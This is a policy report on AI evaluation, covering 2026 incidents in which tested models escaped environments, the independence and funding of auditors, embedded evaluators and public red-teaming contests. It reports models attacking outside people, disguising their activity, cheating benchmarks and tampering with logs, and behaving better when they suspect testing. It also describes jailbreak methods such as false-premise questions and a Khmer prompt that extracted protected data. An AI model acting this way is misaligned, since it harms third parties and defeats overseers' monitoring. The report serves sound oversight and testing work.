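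AISI's experiments gave similar results. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on during its task, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16, the model still attacked in every sample, although when asked directly it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in the experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. The researchers simulated all the responses, and no real person was involved.

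AISI described the behaviour as new, while Anthropic sees its own four incidents as severe forms of known problems, with no concealment and no coordination between agents. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Anthropic's covers only its own incidents. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 tried to disguise what it had done, and one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. Anthropic's September assessment alone therefore gives too mild a picture of the model.

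### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings about the Hugging Face attack and let outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was working for METR under contract.

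About 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, had been using an unauthorised message board. According to Greenblatt (2026), they found a way to cheat on the whole benchmark within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

OpenAI limited the investigation to 7–13 July. That period covers the height of the attack, but the activity leading up to it began in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did that week much better than why nobody had stopped them in the preceding two months. Redwood Research adds that the investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and that checking its claims was outside their scope.

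OpenAI could also redact their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. They did change some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback.

The work used about $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), citing *TIME*. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. At one minute per message, three people reading eight hours a day would need almost ten working weeks to get through them. The investigators planned for two days and took six, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. Greenblatt called the result a "slop-vestigation". A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

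There is no sign that the free credits softened the findings, which are unflattering to OpenAI. One donation does not make METR financially dependent on OpenAI, but this investigation did depend on the company. A company that supplies the credits, building and records for an inquiry can limit it by providing less of any of them, without editing the report.

Public funding for computing power, which Ee and colleagues suggested for testers in 2024, would solve only part of the problem, because investigators would still need a model to read the messages. Using a competitor's model would avoid relying on a model that took part in the attack to describe it, but would give the competitor OpenAI's confidential records. Investigators could instead check a random sample of the model's work by hand, but that takes more time than OpenAI's visitors had.

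One reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI's restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, and wanted the law to require it if companies would not grant it voluntarily. Anthropic's agreement with METR provides some of that access. It runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. But Anthropic offered those terms voluntarily, and another company could refuse to.

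### Containment as a professional skill

Irregular's exercises were demanding enough that several leading developers used them. An assessment of its skill at attacking systems would probably have rated it highly, but would have missed the fault that let models out of the test environment. The faulty set-up affected several developers because they all relied on the same evaluator, which is a risk in a profession this small. Irregular says it has since fixed all the known problems.

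Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists precautions the company now asks outsiders to take before they test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The test environment should have no internet access by default, and testers should check this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close human supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution. The prompt should give limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"). In Anthropic's own tests, the statement that the models had no internet access was false, which gave them a reason to treat everything they could reach as part of the exercise.

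Clear instructions do help. In AISI's later simulated exercise, GPT-6 Astra hardly ever attacked outside targets once the instructions ruled out internet access. But the three attacks by Mythos 5 despite an explicit prohibition show why testers can't depend on instructions. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November 2026, also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

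Someone also has to watch the test as it runs. AISI took three days to notice the behaviour, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. The monitor needs to follow the model's actions and network traffic as well as its reasoning. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old transcripts, the ones that reviewed the model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught such behaviour.

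A monitor is of little use unless someone has the authority to stop the test. AISI and Anthropic could each shut down their own evaluations on the day they found a problem. Authority is less clear when a developer supplies the model and an evaluator runs the environment, since each may wait for the other to act. The contract should let either party stop the test immediately, even if that delays a launch. The Australian guidance tells organisations to rehearse emergency shutdowns and make sure operators can isolate systems.

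Afterwards, the tester must tell the people affected, who may need to replace stolen credentials or look for further damage. AISI worked with GitHub, the platform that hosted the open-source project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted. Victims remain exposed while an evaluator waits for a developer's public relations staff to approve such a message.

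The Record reports that the incidents have raised questions among policymakers about liability, which remains unsettled. In Anthropic's tests with Irregular, Anthropic supplied the model and the prompt, and Irregular supplied the faulty environment, so an injured company could reasonably blame both. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which is a good way to improve security but does not settle who would pay for the damage. A small evaluator without insurance might be unable to pay.

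The bank rules require testers to manage the test's risks and carry insurance, and they let the bank's test leader suspend an attack. The AI rules require much less. California must consider cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to revoke an IVO's designation, but SB 813's minimum criteria for granting one do not include containment. Incident-reporting laws in California and New York apply to developers, not to the evaluators they hire. The EU's code sets out testers' skills, time and access in detail. That access includes the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, which makes good containment more important.

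The newer guidance is voluntary or depends on a contract. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is not trying to impose requirements on developers. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished its voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities within weeks of the breaches. The text was still unpublished in September, so outsiders could not tell whether it covered containment.

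### What a safer test would have missed

AISI describes the conduct it saw as just the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover. There is a good case for this view, because Anthropic's pre-release audits had found no sign of misconduct this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. In a sealed environment, Mythos 5 might simply have failed the task. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack calls it a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

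But leaving access open reveals nothing unless somebody is watching. Anthropic learned nothing from the January incident until August, and the companies that its models had entered bore the risk without having agreed to it. A live monitor could have blocked the first attempt to attack an outsider and recorded it as evidence, but it would not have recorded some of what followed, such as Mythos 5's attempt to disguise its activity after somebody challenged it.

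Simulations can recover part of this. AISI studied the attack on the maintainer by using software to imitate the outside world, but its staff knew what to imitate only after the real incident. AISI also left GPT-6 Astra out of that experiment because the model too often treated the scenario as a possible simulation.

The real test ended without serious damage partly through luck. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being careful. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and resumed most of its work around 1 October with tighter network controls and live monitoring. Staff can still give a model internet access, but must now justify each decision to do so.

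## What skills, independence and access a requirement should demand

The breaches of 2026 made safe operation a skill that evaluators need. Existing rules differ on what skills testers must have, who chooses them, who pays them and what they can see.

| Case | Required skills | Who selects the tester | Who pays | Access | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra | None set by law | OpenAI | Varies by evaluator | OpenAI decides | OpenAI; the public sees the system card and some evaluators' reports |
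| US order of 2023 (revoked) | None | Developer, which could use its own staff | Developer | Not specified | Federal government |
| US voluntary framework of 2026 | Unpublished | Government, which does the testing | Government | A version close to launch | Government and developer |
| EU code of practice | Technical skill and knowledge of the risk | Developer | Not fixed, but the evaluator may not depend on the developer's money | "Adequate", with internals "as appropriate" | AI Office; evaluators may publish |
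| China's standard | Sets question counts instead | Developer; officials run their own test | Developer, for its own test | Officials get user accounts | Developer and regulator |
| EU bank tests | Years of experience, references, insurance | Bank, unless the regulator objects | Bank | Live systems, with help if testers get stuck | Bank and regulators |
| California's SB 813 | Expertise in assessing AI risks | State designates, developer chooses | Developer, at market rates | Not among the minimum criteria | Client; the state gets a yearly report on methods |
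| Illinois's SB 315 | "Generally accepted auditing standards" | Developer | Developer | All materials reasonably necessary | State officials; the public sees a summary |

The company being tested hires any private outside tester, and only the bank regulators can veto its choice. None of these rules requires testers to prove their skill on a system with known faults.

### Four kinds of skill

A red team needs people who can attack a model, like the fraud investigator who kept up her story about the oil rig for thirty messages. It also needs subject experts. A virologist can tell a working protocol from one that only sounds right. A child-safety specialist may recognise grooming in a conversation where each message looks harmless, and a native speaker of Portuguese will know whether a fake tax notice could fool people in Porto.

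Measurement is a separate skill from subject expertise. UK AISI advises evaluators to decide whether they want to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, to check quality by reading transcripts, and to report enough detail for others to repeat the test. OpenAI's protein test failed as a measurement, even if its biology was sound. Running tests safely requires different knowledge again, as the escapes from Irregular's exercises showed.

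One licence can hardly cover all these skills. An exam in everything would exclude a virologist who cannot configure a firewall, while an exam in one skill would let people sell services that require the others. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose an accreditation programme with tiered certificates and endorsements for specialities. Organisations that lack some of the expertise could subcontract or form consortia. A law could build on this by placing the requirement on the team, which would have to state who supplies each skill for each risk. Safe operation should be compulsory for any team that handles a model with lowered safeguards.

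Regulators then have to decide what counts as proof of skill. Credentials are easy to check and work fairly well for subject knowledge, but a doctorate in virology doesn't show that someone can jailbreak a chatbot. A track record is more relevant but hard for outsiders to judge. An evaluator that found no faults in five models may have tested five good models or missed the same fault in each, and the reports that would show which are often confidential.

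Tested performance comes closest to showing what a regulator needs to know about an applicant's skill. A regulator could plant ten faults in a model, such as a phrase that switches off its refusals, and give applicants two weeks to look for them. The student from Porto could pass without a degree. But with only ten faults, the results would be imprecise. An applicant who finds eight has a true detection rate between about 44% and 97%, at 95% confidence. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and the regulator would need new faults for each round. The test is still worth running for attack skill because the alternatives are so poor.

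### The environmental auditors of Gujarat

A skilled tester may still slant the report to please the client. Unusually good evidence on this comes from outside AI. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial in Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions.

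The auditors had to meet strict rules on qualifications and conduct. Each team of four needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and had to renew its certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification for false reports. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. Proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors presumably didn't take them.

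The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left about half under the old system and changed several things at once for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
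- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these checks, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just within it. The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the result held when the researchers compared each firm's audits under the two systems. The reform therefore seems to have changed how auditors behaved, rather than only attracting more honest ones. The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

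The trial made all the changes at once, so it cannot show how much each one contributed, although Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself. They think the parts depend on one another. Without checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win clients. The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the trial also doesn't show whether polluters would accept a levy.

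Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other sectors. But the incentive is much the same in AI, and the trial is evidence against relying on credentials, rotation and the threat of losing a licence in any law, since Gujarat had all three and more than a quarter of its audits were still false.

The remedy is harder to apply to AI than the diagnosis, because clean results are harder to check. A second team can check a pollution reading by measuring the sulphur dioxide from the same chimney ten days later. A second red team can repeat a successful attack on the same version of a model, but if the first team found no faults, the second has to do its own search. Planted faults could help here too. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which whoever hires an agent secretly changes something and sees whether the agent reports it.

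Random assignment also requires many interchangeable auditors. Between 34 and 42 audit firms worked in the Gujarat trial each year, all measuring the same pollutants. Choosing at random between SecureBio and Apollo would make little sense, because SecureBio specialises in biology and Apollo in AI deception. Honest reports mattered in Gujarat because the regulator acted on violations, sometimes by having a plant's electricity cut off. Few AI regulators have comparable powers. There is also no sign that AI evaluators invent results, as some of the Gujarat auditors evidently did. If AI evaluators are biased, the bias is more likely to affect what they choose to test and how hard they push for access.

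### Who should pay

Having companies pay for their own audits puts the cost on whoever creates the risk and requires no new institution, but the arrangement has a poor record elsewhere. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. California's ban on fees that depend on the result would not remove this pressure to please paying clients. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

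A pooled fund would be closer to the Gujarat reform. Developers would pay a levy, perhaps in proportion to the computing power they use for training, and an independent board would choose the evaluators and set their fees. An evaluator could then publish an unflattering report without losing its income. But developers would lobby over the levy and the board. A single board could also put an evaluator out of business because it disliked the evaluator's unusual methods, so several funds would be safer than one.

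Government testers don't need a developer's money, and the UK AI Security Institute found behaviour in GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's own test had missed. But they do depend on politicians, and in June 2026 US officials told the government's testing unit to pause its public reports. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that governments alone have enough expertise, staff and speed. A government team might do more good by repeating a random fifth of the private evaluators' work, as the engineering colleges did, than by trying to test every model itself.

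### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised something similar. On 18 September more than 100 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

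- Evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and take no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise, which may report where they disagree.
- Evaluators can speak to the board and publish their findings, subject only to a time-limited redaction process for sensitive material.
- The company may not retaliate, and evaluators can count on funding after an unflattering report.
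- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff.

Some signatories lead organisations that would do this work, so they have an interest in generous terms. The conditions are sensible anyway.

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* meet some of the conditions. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, takes no fee for its six-week pilot, although OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and workspace. Transluce keeps editorial control and can take a dispute to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report. But Transluce states that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, decides on any request for more access and can ask it to redact non-public information.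 Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is bad because the public has no other way to learn about those models.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let Apollo publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

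The arrangement was already under strain in early December. Apollo had planned to send six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developer. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had cut the assignment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way Apollo can only complain or leave, because the agreement is voluntary.

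Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, finds the comparison badly misleading because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties that close might have to step aside. None of this shows that METR has been lenient with anyone, and its disclosure counts in its favour. But a law that relies on embedded evaluators should give them a right of access and let a regulator appoint them.

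### What black-box testing cannot show

A tester with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs. If the model behaves well, the tester cannot tell whether that depends on the model recognising that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages suggesting that it was being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A black-box tester cannot make these edits, and would have mistaken the better behaviour for the model's normal behaviour.

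Reading the chain of thought isn't enough either, because a model may suspect a test without writing that it does. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Mythos Preview, meaning the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, and found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%. The model put such awareness into words at a rate of 0.8%.

Apollo Research also argues, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Such a test also doesn't show whether a company monitors the models its own staff use. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would gain from wider access, but its argument holds whether or not the reader trusts Apollo.

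Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators should get equivalents of whatever methods the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need them. This rule would keep up with the field without amendment, but by itself it would reward developers for evaluating less thoroughly, since a company that never studied its model's internals wouldn't have to give outsiders the means to do so. Apollo therefore adds a minimum that includes access to the model's raw chain of thought, a version with fewer safeguards, the ability to train the model further, and the model's internal activity.

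Charnock and colleagues devised levels for the EU code that grade the access a tester receives. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's conclusions. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for advanced AI in general. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at the organisation as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any material deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

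AAL-4 is therefore impossible to meet today, so AAL-2 is a more useful target for a law. It would combine the strengths of an Illinois audit with those of a SecureBio test. Brundage and colleagues would also attach conditions to every audit conclusion and have the conclusion lapse when those conditions no longer hold. This would stop a company from using an old audit to advertise a newer model.

Developers have good reason to hesitate over granting deep access, which could expose their models to theft. Evaluators also need to protect their test questions, which a developer can see and could train on if the tests run through its ordinary interface. In August 2026 AVERI tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see, while Google kept its own assets hidden from AVERI. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the method relied partly on hardware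 that can prove which software it is running. The method reduces the need for trust, but testers still had to trust Google for part of the process.

### Too few evaluators

Most expertise in the safety of advanced AI is inside the companies that build it, as a commentary in Fortune observed in August 2026. Few outside groups work in the field, so the same names recur. Apollo, for example, reported in May that it had been working with all the leading laboratories on their pre-release tests.

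Embedded evaluation would put more strain on the supply of evaluators. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord hosted four teams the size of Apollo's all year, they would need 144 people, four times the staff of the EU AI Office's evaluation unit.

Strict entry rules could make this worse. The leader of a European bank's red team needs five years of experience. If foundation models had the same rule, someone who started attacking chatbots when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would have only four years by the end of 2026. The rule would favour people who had worked on earlier language models, many of them at the companies whose models are now being tested. But banning those companies' former staff would exclude much of the available talent.

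A narrower rule would do less damage. It could bar a former OpenAI engineer from testing OpenAI's models for a year but let her test Google's if she had sold her OpenAI shares and did not stand to gain from a bad report on Google. Newcomers could start with a provisional licence to test for one kind of risk, supervised by a more experienced team, and earn a full licence by finding planted faults.

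Law can also discourage people who would otherwise do this work unpaid. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for researchers and auditors who act in good faith, provided they follow established good practice. That condition matters after the summer of 2026, because protection shouldn't cover an evaluator who never checked whether the test environment was connected to the internet.

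## Red-teaming and public trust

Most people who use a chatbot will never read its system card, so their trust depends more on what they hear about the testing and who did it. In August 2023, the organisers of a contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, let members of the public do the testing.

### What 2,244 visitors found

The idea came from the previous year's conference, where, according to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, an organiser set up image generators at a demonstration table and showed visitors how to break them. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists eight developers that supplied language models for the 2023 event: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. The White House science office sponsored the contest.

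Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models. One of the organising groups flew in 220 students from 18 states to participate. A community college student told Michigan Public (2023) that anyone could take part because the attacks used words instead of code.

The organisers set 21 tasks. Participants who thought they had completed one submitted the conversation for grading, and the three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth $4,500. The results for seven of the tasks show how much the difficulty varied:

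| Task: get the model to... | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Do maths wrongly | 1,668 | 76% |
| Invent a place and insist that it exists | 1,069 | 61% |
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | More than half |
| Invent or misstate a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat a minority and a majority inconsistently through overcorrection | 191 | 40% |
| Call one group of people less valuable than another | 773 | 24% |
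| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

These percentages are easy to misread. The 76% means that graders agreed with about three-quarters of the people who thought they had caught a model doing bad maths, not that the models got three-quarters of their sums wrong. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 6,384 submissions, of which graders accepted 2,702. That is 42% of submissions (the slides print 45.39%, which doesn't match their totals) or 15.5% of conversations. A company could quote the lower figure to look safe and a critic could quote the higher one, but neither measures how often chatbots fail ordinary users.

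The visitors' findings about how chatbots fail were more useful. Familiar hacking tricks often did badly. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*. Asking a question with a mistake in it worked much better. Qatar is not a significant iron producer, but when one contestant asked how its position as the world's biggest producer affected the world economy, the chatbot replied with details of the country's high-quality ore.

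A user can make that kind of mistake without intending an attack. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the organisers' report, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm users' false beliefs. A red team of security specialists might well have focused on the elaborate tricks.

Anyone could take part, and the testers varied in skill. Graders accepted 58 of the three winners' 72 submissions (81%), nearly twice the overall rate. Participants also chose what to attack, and they held twelve times as many conversations about the credit card as about overcorrection, so a regulator who wanted evidence on discrimination would have had to steer them towards it.

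### Eight months to a report

The organisers released basic totals within weeks but published their full report on 3 April 2024, nearly eight months after the event, according to Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024). At the pace of OpenAI's recent releases, a report that took that long today could describe a model its developer had already replaced more than once.

Readers also could not use the report to decide which chatbot to trust. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the report's summary and stated limits. The data did not identify the companies, and the models were not comparable anyway, because some were research models with little safety training and others were systems with extra layers of safeguards. Anonymity probably made it easier to get eight competitors to take part, but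 it also meant that none had to answer publicly for its own results.

One of the report's five authors was affiliated with Google and another with Cohere, and both companies' models were among those tested. The organisers also showed the report to their government, corporate and civil society partners before publication. They say they did the analysis independently, and the results are unflattering to the industry. Still, a sceptical reader would have preferred authors from organisations whose models were not being tested.

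Later public exercises fixed some of these problems. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) called DEF CON's 2024 contest "less flashy and more procedural". The contest used one model, OLMo, and participants were asked for evidence of a systematic flaw instead of one bad answer. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 participants filed 200 reports, and that a panel from OLMo's own safety programme paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available in bounties. To earn a bounty, participants had to show that the model's public documentation needed to disclose more. Outsiders could check that result, though the developer's staff still decided which reports counted. Fewer people took part than in 2023, perhaps because the work was harder or because the White House no longer publicised the contest.

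In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan ran a month-long contest on AI agents. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes against 22 models, and published a summary about five weeks after the contest closed. So the organizers of a large public exercise can report at least an outline of the results in less than eight months.

Singapore's 2026 exercise shows why it helps to involve people from many places. *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* (2026), by IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, describes one comparison in which getting a model to reveal protected information took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques in English. In Khmer, the model revealed the information as soon as someone asked whether it knew any special words. An English-speaking red team could have honestly reported that the safeguard was fairly robust, but Khmer-speaking users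 would have had no reason to believe the report.

### Who takes part and who sets the targets

The public can join a test without having much say in its purpose. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a study by the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events. They found that these events let people evaluate systems that companies had already built, but gave them no direct influence over systems still in development. At DEF CON, for example, a visitor could show that a chatbot invented laws but had no way to argue that it shouldn't be sold as a legal adviser.

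Organisers also exert control by choosing the tasks. The 21 tasks at DEF CON ensured that somebody looked at each known problem. But one practitioner told the researchers that people who receive a list of risks tend to fall back on it, even when the organisers encourage them to look elsewhere. Anthropic had instead asked paid crowdworkers to make a model behave badly and to judge for themselves what was harmful. Some wrote one template for an insult and changed a word or two each time, because they earned more by working faster.

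The interviewees disagreed about who belongs on a red team. An expert in AI governance complained that companies were recruiting people "off the street" and asked why anyone should believe their results. Others thought professionals were the wrong people to represent ordinary users. A professional might miss the problem that one community college student found when she asked a model about her small home town in India and got only a general answer.

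A public exercise can educate people even if it changes nothing in the model. A security practitioner hoped that visitors would see how easily they could make a chatbot say anything and conclude, "maybe I shouldn't trust it". People who have seen a chatbot describe Qatar's iron industry can better decide when to rely on one. Helping them decide seems a better goal for red-teaming than raising trust in general, although the practitioner's hoped-for result would count as a failure if the goal were to raise trust.

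Some participants doubted the companies' motives. One student worried that the events made companies look good while they were really "harvesting data" from people who might not understand what they were giving away. Professional consultants complained that the companies that hired them rarely told them what had been done about the problems they found. Some consultants even kept a safety problem from the company, because reporting it might bring it under their non-disclosure agreement and stop them from discussing it publicly later.

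Most of the interviews date from 2023. The interviewees were already involved in red-teaming, so the study can't show what the wider public thinks.

### Wanting tests and trusting AI

Surveys come closer to that, but they often measure support for testing rather than trust. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy think tank, asked roughly 3,000 American adults about both in *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025). About seven in ten thought independent experts should run safety tests on AI, about half wanted the government to, and fewer than four in ten wanted the companies to. Yet only about three in ten trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions.

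People who distrust AI have the most reason to want it checked, but independent tests may not win them over. The tests may also miss the risks that worry them. Someone who fears that an AI system will unfairly reject her loan application, for example, learns nothing relevant from a report that a model refuses to help with pathogens.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The labels increased people's trust and willingness to use the systems, especially when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy and data protection more readily than worries about how well the system worked.

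The study tested whether a label raises trust, but not whether people can tell a demanding audit from an easy one. If they can't, honest and dishonest auditors can both benefit from the label, and a company has little commercial reason to pay for the demanding audit. California's AB 1405 could create the same problem if customers take the registration number in an auditor's advertising as a sign of skill.

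### Security theater

"Security theater" is a term for precautions that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues used the phrase in the subtitle of their paper on red-teaming, and the same worry came up in the Data & Society interviews. One interviewee, a security practitioner, called red-teaming "kind of a waste of time" when developers have no process for acting on the results. Another said it gets so much attention anyway because anyone can understand a shocking picture from a chatbot, whereas explaining why the model produced it is very hard.

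The objection is strongest when red-teaming finds no problems. The same interviewee compared red-teaming to a rapid Covid test, which is fairly reliable when positive but proves little when negative. A company that announces that "experts red-teamed our model" encourages customers to treat a negative result as proof that the model is safe. The claim can be true even if the experts had only three days, could reach the model only through a chat window and knew no Khmer.

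The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual abuse, argues in *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* that people should look past headline figures and ask how a company tests, for which risks, and what it does with the findings. It does not want to reward the companies "that report the fewest failures". Its members would benefit if the public judged their failures leniently, but the reasoning is sound, since a company may report few failures because it did little testing.

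Unfavourable findings are more informative than favourable ones because a company that only wants to look safe has less reason to publish them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 50 careful companies and 50 careless ones. If all 100 announce that their red teams found no serious problems, customers cannot use the announcements to tell them apart. But if 30 of the careful companies and 3 of the careless ones each publish a serious fault, the method that found it and the result of a retest, a customer who picks one of those 33 at random has a 91% chance of picking a careful one. The effect would shrink if careless companies started publishing small faults to look careful. Publishing the method makes this tactic harder, because other testers can use it to look for larger faults.

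The GPT-6 Astra card partly passes this test because it reports that the UK AI Security Institute found attacks that OpenAI's own testing had missed. This shows readers that the outside testing was substantive.

Publishing everything would have drawbacks. Singh and colleagues point out that compulsory disclosure could lead companies to test less often or to choose tests they can easily pass. Organisations in other fields have taken vulnerable computers offline before a security test to avoid embarrassment. Details of an unrepaired flaw can also help attackers. Singh and colleagues suggest coordinated disclosure, as in computer security, but that works less well when a model's flaw has no complete fix. Somebody would also still have to decide when the public must be told.

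### A shelved model and a resignation

In the autumn of 2026, two events gave the public unusual evidence about OpenAI's testing. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She explained that it had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for instructions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

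OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is much better evidence that tests matter than another report finding no problems would have been. The *Wall Street Journal*, as summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), described the model as a major expected improvement, particularly at working without human help. OpenAI gave up a flagship product that customers would probably have paid for, which companies do not usually do when their testing is security theater.

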